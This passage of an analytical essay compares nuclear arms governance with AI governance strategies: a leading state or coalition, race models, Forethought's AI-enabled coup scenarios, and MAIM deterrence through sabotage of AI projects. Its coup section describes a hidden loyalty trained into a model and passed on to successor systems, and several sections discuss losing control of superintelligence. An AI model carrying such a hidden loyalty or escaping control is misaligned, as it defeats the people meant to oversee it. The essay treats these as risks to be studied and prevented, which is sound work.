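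The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to the headline of РИА Новости's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue and thinks they should not focus on such issues. The inspections and the ban on new nuclear states do not depend on a final document, so the treaty still works from day to day. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, nevertheless finds members still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting harm than the missing document. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors can see that inspections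 did not protect Iran's plants and that nobody has bombed North Korea's.

### Nuclear-free towns and regions

Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free zone in November 1980, and more than a hundred other British councils followed. The councils had no power over the country's missiles, but they had duties in civil defence. In 1982 the government had to call off a national exercise, Hard Rock, after many councils refused to take part. In 1983 it passed regulations that required councils to cooperate, and American cruise missiles arrived in Berkshire that November as planned. In the United States, a federal court struck down an ordinance in Oakland, California, that restricted nuclear weapons work in the city.

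The Japanese city of Kobe had more effect because it controlled a port that a navy wanted to use. Since 1975 it has asked foreign warships to certify that they carry no nuclear weapons. The US Navy does not usually reveal what its ships carry, so it stayed away for fifty years and used other Japanese ports. In 2025 an American minesweeper visited Kobe without a certificate.

Citizens achieved more by producing information. From 1958, volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected children's milk teeth, and scientists found more radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in the teeth of children born later. The results helped build support for the 1963 test ban.

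Regional zones have legal force because states create them. Latin American governments agreed the first one in an inhabited region in 1967, after the Cuban crisis had shown them the danger of hosting another country's missiles. Mexico led the negotiations. All five recognised nuclear states later promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Argentina and Brazil, which had secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 so that each country's experts could inspect the other's plants, but they stayed effectively outside the zone until 1994. Their arrangement is an example of Ostrom's polycentric governance, because the two neighbours check each other and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them both. Similar zones now cover Africa, South-East Asia, Central Asia and the South Pacific. These zones keep nuclear weapons out of places where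 the great powers might have stationed them, but do not reduce the number elsewhere.

### What worked, and what was luck

The answers to the five questions differ a good deal.

| | American monopoly | Baruch Plan | Mutual deterrence | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Local and regional zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The United States | All members | Each rival | All members | The zone's members |
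| Who verifies? | Nobody on the spot | The authority, as owner | Satellites, and inspectors if a treaty allows them | International inspectors | Nobody in towns, inspectors in regions |
| Who enforces? | American bombers | The Security Council without a veto | Each rival, by retaliating | The Security Council with a veto | Mostly public opinion |
| Who is bound? | Everyone else | Everyone, America last | Both rivals | Mainly states without the bomb | Only the zone |
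| Who can leave? | Any state that builds a bomb in secret | Nobody lawfully | Either rival, at the risk of a race | Any member, on three months' notice | Any member |

The Baruch Plan has the best answers on paper, but it is the only approach that nobody tried. Deterrence did most to restrain the superpowers, and it gave them a reason to want the hotline and the arms treaties. But it gave countries without the bomb only an incentive to get one. Inspections and American protection together did most to remove that incentive. It is hard to credit this to a single vision, since American guarantees made a liberal treaty acceptable, and those guarantees were believable partly because American nuclear forces balanced Soviet ones.

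Some of the credit for avoiding nuclear war belongs to luck rather than to any of the four visions. Acheson had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and later attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". A less sceptical officer might have been on duty in Petrov's place. A realist can reply that several people usually stand between a false alarm and a war, and that leaders have strong reasons to doubt a report of a suicidal attack. That makes luck less important in any one incident, but the risk added up over many incidents.

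Physics also made nuclear weapons easier to control. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes expensive equipment and a raw material that inspectors can trace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. Inspectors could not have kept track of such common materials, and governments could not have deterred everyone who had them.

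## Artificial intelligence under one leading state or coalition

A lead in AI might matter more than America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb did, because AI can help build better AI. This possibility has revived the idea that one state, or a coalition around it, could get far enough ahead to set the rules for everyone else.

### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two projects develop AI at the same speed and one is six months ahead. As long as people do the research, the lead stays at six months. Now suppose the leader's systems become good enough to take over the research and do it ten times as fast. In the six months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader makes five years' worth of progress.

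Researchers call this self-reinforcing process an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that its early stages may already be visible in the work coding agents do for AI developers. They acknowledge that it may go more slowly than people who predict it expect, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. In the example, the leader would also gain less if its research had to wait for new chips or if its rival stole the results.

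In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took only days or weeks, two independent projects would be unlikely to take it at the same time. The first could then gain a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to overcome all rivals. If the step took years, several projects could keep pace with each other. A project with a decisive advantage could form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency might be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

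The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to take over the world, and a state or coalition that led in AI might show the same restraint, but it could have less reason to. American leaders in the 1940s had few bombs, could not be sure of winning and would have had to kill millions of people. Those reasons for restraint would largely disappear if a superintelligence could disarm other countries without bloodshed.

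### When a project becomes a government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes how a single AI project could become dominant without anyone planning it. The developers of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) have to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then also control the systems that the AGI builds. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

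How likely an AI project is to become a world government depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, how little the project needs from outsiders, and who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. A state has no such authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading state gave them its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

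A consortium of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to stop. Forethought still prefers one to a single-state project, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Replacing outside checks with checks among members is worthwhile only if no member can seize the system before the others react.

Forethought would limit the consortium to democracies. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global one, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that replacing one ruler with a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, whereas then including everyone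 on earth multiplies it by only about eighty. The people left out would probably still object, because they would have a government they had not consented to.

Members would have fixed, weighted votes. One vote per country would give people in about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times the voting power of people in the United States, while one vote per person would let a member gain power by creating digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite consortium Intelsat did, and the members would negotiate a better one with the help of AI. Forethought holds these conclusions only weakly. The expiry date looks like the part most likely to fail, since whoever controlled the system by then would have to agree to renegotiate that control.

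### The strategy of a democratic lead

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for American leadership. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely and build a healthy lead, then use some of it for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. As Rendall and colleagues describe the plan, Washington would then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

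Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coalition version that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente". Democracies would seek a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing their supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping important chips and equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the technology's benefits with more and more countries in return for support. The proposal resembles Ikenberry's account of 1945, in which weaker states accept a leader that gives them something in return.

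Amodei has since put more weight on dangers from his own side. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still opposed selling advanced chips to China, but he also warned that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens, and he counted AI companies among the possible threats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

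The Trump administration has stayed closer to the original idea. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, it promised to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centres and export American AI to allies. Rendall and colleagues criticise the administration for showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. This is a little harsh, since the plan also supports research on controlling AI and tests of advanced models for national security risks, though these are a small part of it.

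In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of minerals, energy and chips. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first members. Washington presents the group as a trusted alternative to "coercive dependencies" on China, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). Pax Silica is the nearest thing to Amodei's coalition, but its members share no AGI project, and it includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies.

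Chip export controls are the coalition's strongest tool. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train leading models. American companies design most of these chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands later added their own limits on equipment exports.

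Trump has applied the controls unevenly. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but relented in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and weaken China's incentive to develop its own. Opponents reply that China will develop its own anyway and use the American ones to catch up sooner.

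Advanced chips are also the best candidate so far for something a club of states could withhold from a country that raced to develop AI. But the United States has used its export controls on chips to stay ahead, and has relaxed them for money rather than in return for Chinese restraint, so they have given China little reason to slow down.

### A model of the race

Supporters of this strategy hope that a leader will use its advantage to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when a leader would do so. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Neglecting safety can add at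 most one point to a team's score, so capability matters more when *μ* is large.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, which is how the government in Katzke and Futerman's example regarded Chinese dominance.

Suppose five teams race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. (Armstrong and colleagues point out that a laboratory may know its budget but not how hard the remaining problems are.) If they all choose the same safety, each has one chance in five of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. When everyone's safety is 0.4, winning is worth 0.4 more than losing, so the cut brings a gain of 0.002. But the team also adds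 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one case in five that it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.002. The gain and the loss cancel out, so no team wants to change, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. In general the teams settle at

s = μ/(en)

where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With *μ* still at 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

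| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility never lowers the risk, because it makes losing worse. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

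Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if hostility is low and skill counts for little. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent when both capabilities are known to both teams and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

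When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. If it leads by 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, it chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake the leader, but it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win, so it does not try. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety.

This is good support for Aschenbrenner's call for a healthy lead, and for a coalition that merges several projects into one. It also reveals a weakness in the plan, because rivals have more to fear from losing if a coalition announces that it will use its lead to gain military superiority. If that raised *e* from 0.5 to 1, the leader would need to be twice as far ahead to be completely safe.

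The result about knowledge does not count against inspections, because teams in the model learn about each other's capability, whereas in an assurance game each state needs to know that the other is being careful. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy may make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Their model includes no agreements, and each team chooses only once, so it cannot show whether a leader that slows down would have time to notice a rival catching up.

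### Can the lead last?

Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the United States was about six months ahead of China in advanced chatbots and software tools. According to Infobae's account of the essay, they think China leads in robotics and industrial automation. In January, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months.

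In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI leads vanish too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and test scores also bunch together as all systems approach full marks. Estimates of the American lead in months suggest that it has lasted without becoming decisive. On those estimates, a leader who wants to pause for safety has about half a year to do so.

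Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter them. A columnist complains in Hindustan Times' *AI wars* that large American companies use such models to save money. A leader that wanted to stop anyone else from building superintelligence would have to watch far more than one rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, and they expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

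Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt doubt that either the United States or China can afford its leading position in AI. They call both countries AI empires because others depend on models, chips and minerals that one of the two can cut off. They argue that empires seldom fall to outside enemies and more often exhaust themselves. The race may therefore be decided by who can pay for it rather than by who reaches AGI first, they suggest (*谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文*, Huxiu's partial Chinese translation, 2026).

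The essay's main example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was so much better than earlier ships that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to start the naval race almost level with Britain. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a Liberal government was introducing old-age pensions. The essay generalises this into a trilemma: a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three.

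Big American technology companies have committed more than 600 billion dollars to capital spending in 2026. In 2024 the US federal government paid about 881 billion dollars in interest, slightly more than the 874 billion it spent on defence, and on current trends interest will be twice the defence budget by about 2036. Under a preliminary plan reported by Bloomberg, China would spend 295 billion dollars over five years on a national network of data centres. The United States can draw on foreign savings because it issues the main reserve currency, while China has to finance its spending at home.

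These numbers do not show that America will run out of money first. Companies and their lenders pay for most of the data centres, so a crash would hurt investors before it hurt the Treasury. Debt also takes decades to weaken a great power, so if an intelligence explosion happened within a few years, the leader could win the race first. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the debt would be easier to bear. The argument is more convincing if progress is gradual, because the leader then has to keep replacing its expensive machines, and a rival that copies its results can spend less.

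### Will the leader stay benevolent?

A state that leads in AI depends on a few companies. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare these companies to the East India companies, which negotiated with rulers on their own terms. They add that no AI company can ship a chip or build a data centre without the state's permission, so power over the technology could end up with executives or officials.

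*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the worst outcome, in which someone uses AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed other people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Someone with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need their cooperation.

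Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and troops with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Someone inside a company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass it on when it helped design its successors and the military's systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup or build weapons. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

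These measures all divide control within the leading state, and a race makes them harder to adopt. Secrecy keeps independent experts out, and a leader in a hurry will want fewer people who can say no. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A company can refuse its government, but doing so may harm it badly, and its competitors can take the contract.

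Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule permanent, so he wanted a democracy to get it first. Rendall and colleagues agree about the danger but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States. A coalition offers more protection than one state if its members hold real control over the system. If they only rent access, they are in the position of the dependent countries in Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt's essay, and the leader can cut them off when they object.

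### Does racing make AI less safe?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or the winner might lose control of the AI. Racing increases the last danger because AGI is faster and easier to build without attention to safety. Competitors have less time for alignment and divert money from it. They also keep secrets, which prevents outsiders from checking their work and makes joint safety research difficult. Even cautious developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

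A lead in AI makes the technology safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Advocates of American leadership can point to Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back its model Mythos, which let people responsible for important software repair flaws that the model could exploit. The columnist in Hindustan Times considers this proof of the value of America's lead, and it is fair evidence that a few months' advantage can protect people. But a company chose to hold the model back, without any law requiring it to.

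An editors' note to Ferguson's *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that asks some companies to let officials review powerful new models 30 days before release. That is about a sixth of a six-month lead. Ferguson's working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) concludes that the only constraints on the AI arms race are financial and physical.

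Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race to superintelligence yet. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Many of them work in the technology industry and gain from it. Rendall and colleagues think the repeated loosening of chip controls suggests that the United States doesn't consistently act as if it were in a race either.

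China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it is spending heavily on data centres and robots. It could do all of this without trying to build superintelligence first, but much of the same equipment would serve both purposes. A secret superintelligence programme would also look like this from outside. Rendall and colleagues do not rule one out, and they warn that China may start racing to build superintelligence if it comes to believe that America is doing so.

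The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's entente proposal, that pursuing a democratic lead in AI harms American national security whatever one thinks of China, because machines would be the only winners of an AGI race. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it doesn't matter which country builds it. He proposes that each government set safety standards for its own companies out of self-interest, and use AI as a controllable tool in the meantime.

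Tegmark's argument is decisive if the winner is almost certain to lose control, but at lower risks it matters who wins. Tegmark says his opponents believe that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own side to build it. They can reply that restraint by a law-abiding country would hand the lead to a worse one. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Abiri quotes both Vance and OpenAI, which warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

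The reply is strong if the rival will build superintelligence whatever America does. If China is not yet trying to, American restraint gives away much less, and an American rush to build it may prompt China to compete. Even against a determined rival, the leader can do some safety work without losing much. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the leader has a selfish reason to publish what it learns about alignment.

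Rivals would still have reason to fear a leader that succeeded. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would tempt excluded countries to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack. It therefore wants the leading project to promise them large benefits and respect for their sovereignty. This is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem, because the leader would have to keep its promise even after its rivals could no longer retaliate.

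## Artificial intelligence under mutual deterrence

Realists would not rely on a leader's promises to rivals that can no longer retaliate. They would have the rivals stop it earlier, while they still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, built a policy on this idea and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. (He left that summer to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.)

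### The proposal

Suppose one power starts a project to build superintelligence. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is finished. Once each power knows that the others would do this, it has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position and only have to recognise it. They deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence.

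The possible threats escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at the milder measures so that they never need the violent ones.

The scheme works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, just as nuclear deterrence relied on limits to missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the powers to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They want developers to protect their models against well-financed terrorists, but not against the best efforts of the most capable states. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response.

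Deterrence is meant to give the powers time. Meanwhile, they would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and compete in ordinary ways, such as making more chips at home. Once relations had improved, they would develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count the scheme as racing, because each side slows the other.

The scheme needs four things.

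- Rivals can see how far a project has progressed.
- They agree on roughly what counts as a bid for dominance.
- They can disable a project before it succeeds.
- Each believes that the other will return its restraint.

A state under threat has little reason to stop unless it trusts its rival to stop too and not to sabotage it anyway.

### When sabotage pays

Suppose a rival's success would cost a state 100, and the conflict that sabotage starts would cost it 20. If *p* is the rival's chance of success, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p*. Sabotage that removes the whole danger costs 20, so it pays once *p* is above 20 per cent. If sabotage averts only half the loss, acting costs 20 + 50*p*, and *p* has to be above 40 per cent. In general, sabotage pays when

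p > C/(aL)

where *L* is the loss from a rival's success, *C* is the cost of the conflict, and *a* is the share of the loss that sabotage averts.

Past sabotage suggests that *a* is often well below 1. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A delay of a few months might matter more in a race for AI, but only if the state that gained the time used it well.

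The chance *p* includes accidents. If a rival has a 15 per cent chance of building superintelligence and controlling it, and a 10 per cent chance of building it and losing control, the total danger is 25 per cent. If the threshold for sabotage is 20 per cent, neither risk alone would justify it, but the two together would. A government might therefore sabotage a project that it would have tolerated from a more careful rival.

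Nobody can measure *p*, and overestimating or underestimating it can be harmful. If the true chance is 10 per cent but a government's advisers put it at 30, the government accepts a conflict with a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. If the true chance is 50 per cent and they put it at 10, the government does nothing and bears an expected loss of 50, when acting would have limited the loss to 20. Governments could guard against false alarms by acting only when the estimate exceeds 35 per cent, but they would then ignore a real danger of 30 per cent.

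Small risks of error also accumulate over time. If two powers watch each other for ten years, and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless attack is about 64 per cent.

Covert sabotage changes the calculation because the attacker hopes to avoid a conflict altogether. If the expected harm to the attacker is only 2, sabotage is worthwhile at any chance of success above 2 per cent, or above 4 per cent if it averts only half the loss. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines such dangers in a set of papers for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a state that would lose little by attacking has no strong reason to hold back, even if the attack will probably fail.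 A state that expects to go unidentified is also hard to deter. Training runs sometimes fail by accident, so a state could also blame a rival for its own bug.

### What rivals can see

Progress in AI is harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can count, because it depends heavily on code and data. The political scientist Sarah Kreps regards this uncertainty as the main source of danger. She argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other in the long period before AGI arrives, so getting through it quickly would be safer, provided rivals can follow each other's progress. AGI might then help governments predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

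Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies already cut corners to keep up with competitors. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and channels of communication that steadied nuclear deterrence, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage has the stronger case, because Kreps's plan depends on openness and a race gives states more reason to be secretive. Kreps acknowledges this, and notes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is not.

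Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on most AI companies is easy and that satellites can detect large data centres. They add that a state able to threaten sabotage can demand inspections, so that data centres running only ordinary services are spared. AI inspectors might one day check a project and report whether it complied without revealing anything else. These answers are reasonable on how to locate the computers but weaker on how to tell what they are doing, and Brundage doubts that signs visible from outside could settle that alone.

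### Where the line lies

The clearest red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems conducting AI research without people. But companies already use AI for part of their research, and they can hand over the rest task by task. If each step raised a rival's chance of success by two percentage points, no single step would seem worth a conflict, yet eight steps would raise a 5 per cent chance to 21 per cent.

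Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are so hard to tell apart that inspections would have to be very intrusive. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This might help with drones, but superintelligence would be dangerous even if it came from a laboratory with no military contracts.

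Brundage sees a critical difference between attacking a rival out of fear and punishing a breach of a published standard. MAIM would be much safer if it worked the second way. But the powers would first have to agree on the standard, and Hendrycks and colleagues present their scheme as a way to stabilise the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations.

### Hiding, hardening and hurrying

A developer could try to put its computers beyond its rivals' reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. This is a good argument against burying one enormous site, but a weaker one against spreading the work among many sites. Mueller notes that America's AI industry is already so extensive that a few small strikes could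 not cripple it.

Protection against hackers and spies is a bigger problem for the scheme. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to such sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on missiles and become dangerously unstable. Suppose a missile strike would avert half the loss but lead to a conflict that did 80 units of harm. The threshold would be 160 per cent, so an attack would never be worthwhile. The leader might conclude that its rival was bluffing, and the rival might attack anyway out of fear.

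Threats may also make the leader hurry. Suppose rivals need six months to detect the final phase of a project and disable it. A leader that takes eight months to finish this phase will lose the project, but one that skips some safety tests might finish in five. Rivals could respond by acting earlier, but they would then have weaker evidence and make more mistakes. The leader could also hide its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded the secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered a decade later.

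Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is already losing. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's critique of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compare such a state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If the leader's project is worth 100 to it and the laggard's is worth 30, the laggard may welcome the destruction of both. To deter the laggard, the leader would have to threaten something other than the laggard's AI, which makes a wider conflict more likely.

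### What a rival's success would cost

The calculation depends on a loss of 100, and Fearon thinks the military part of that loss is exaggerated. He argues that AGI would not let a state conquer a rival that has well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm the rival, the state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that it could never test in reality. Building a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder, and the rival could still smuggle a bomb across the border. North Korea's bombs protect it from invasion by countries with far larger economies.

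If Fearon is right and the loss is 30, completely effective sabotage is worthwhile only when the probability of that loss exceeds 67 per cent, and sabotage that averts half the loss is never worthwhile. His argument about invasion is persuasive. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten people, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear a loss of control as much as a rival's victory. Fearon also expects AGI to help small groups make biological weapons, a danger that mutual threats between great powers would do little to prevent.

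Governments have overestimated such losses before. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear programme and raised the idea with Moscow, but did not act. China tested a bomb in 1964, and eight years later President Nixon visited Beijing. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military benefits.

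The loss also depends on what happens after one state builds advanced AI first. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans lead and then copy them, in which case it would rather spy on American laboratories than disable them. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats the sprint to advanced AI as only part of a longer contest in which accidents and disruption also affect the outcome, and finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the sprint pull ahead later.

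### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, would rather make sabotage pointless than leave AI projects open to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack. The proposal draws on the nuclear rivalry, which stabilised as each side learned to protect its ability to strike back.

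In the worked example, resilience lowers *a*. If sabotage would avert only a fifth of the loss, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, so even a state certain that its rival would succeed would gain nothing by attacking. But rivals would then have lost their means of stopping the leader. Resilience is therefore better at preventing a war over AI than at preventing a reckless project. Hendrycks and colleagues accept a greater danger of conflict because they want to prevent both domination and a loss of control.

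In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance rather than threats of preventive war. Each side needs to believe that the other will hold back, and his proposal comes closer to meeting that need. Mueller warns that resilience and assurance can conflict, because a state that protects itself as well as possible cannot also reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

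### States that are neither power

A working balance would protect other countries from domination by one superpower, and they would not have to pay for it. But they would have no say in where the superpowers drew the line or when to enforce it. A country that hosted a large American data centre could become a target in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, much as Belgium and Poland had to accept the bargains the great powers made in 1815. Controls meant to keep dangerous models and chips from terrorists could also leave smaller countries dependent on whichever power supplied them.

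A multi-sovereign version of the scheme, proposed in 2026, would give such countries a larger role. An international organisation would develop advanced AI in a few secure facilities that held most of the computing power for it. Each member state would keep its own means of monitoring and halting the work, so that neither the organisation nor any single power could seize control. Countries such as France and Britain could start by forming a coalition and announcing in advance what sort of project would make them intervene.

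More states keeping watch could mean more false alarms. If ten states could each disable a project, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake, at least one needless attack within ten years would be almost certain. But shared access should make mistakes rarer. If it cut each state's annual chance to 0.2 per cent, the ten-year risk would be about 18 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for two powers judging from outside with a 5 per cent annual chance each. The great powers would still have to hand over their most valuable computers, and the American and Soviet governments could not agree to anything comparable for uranium in 1946.

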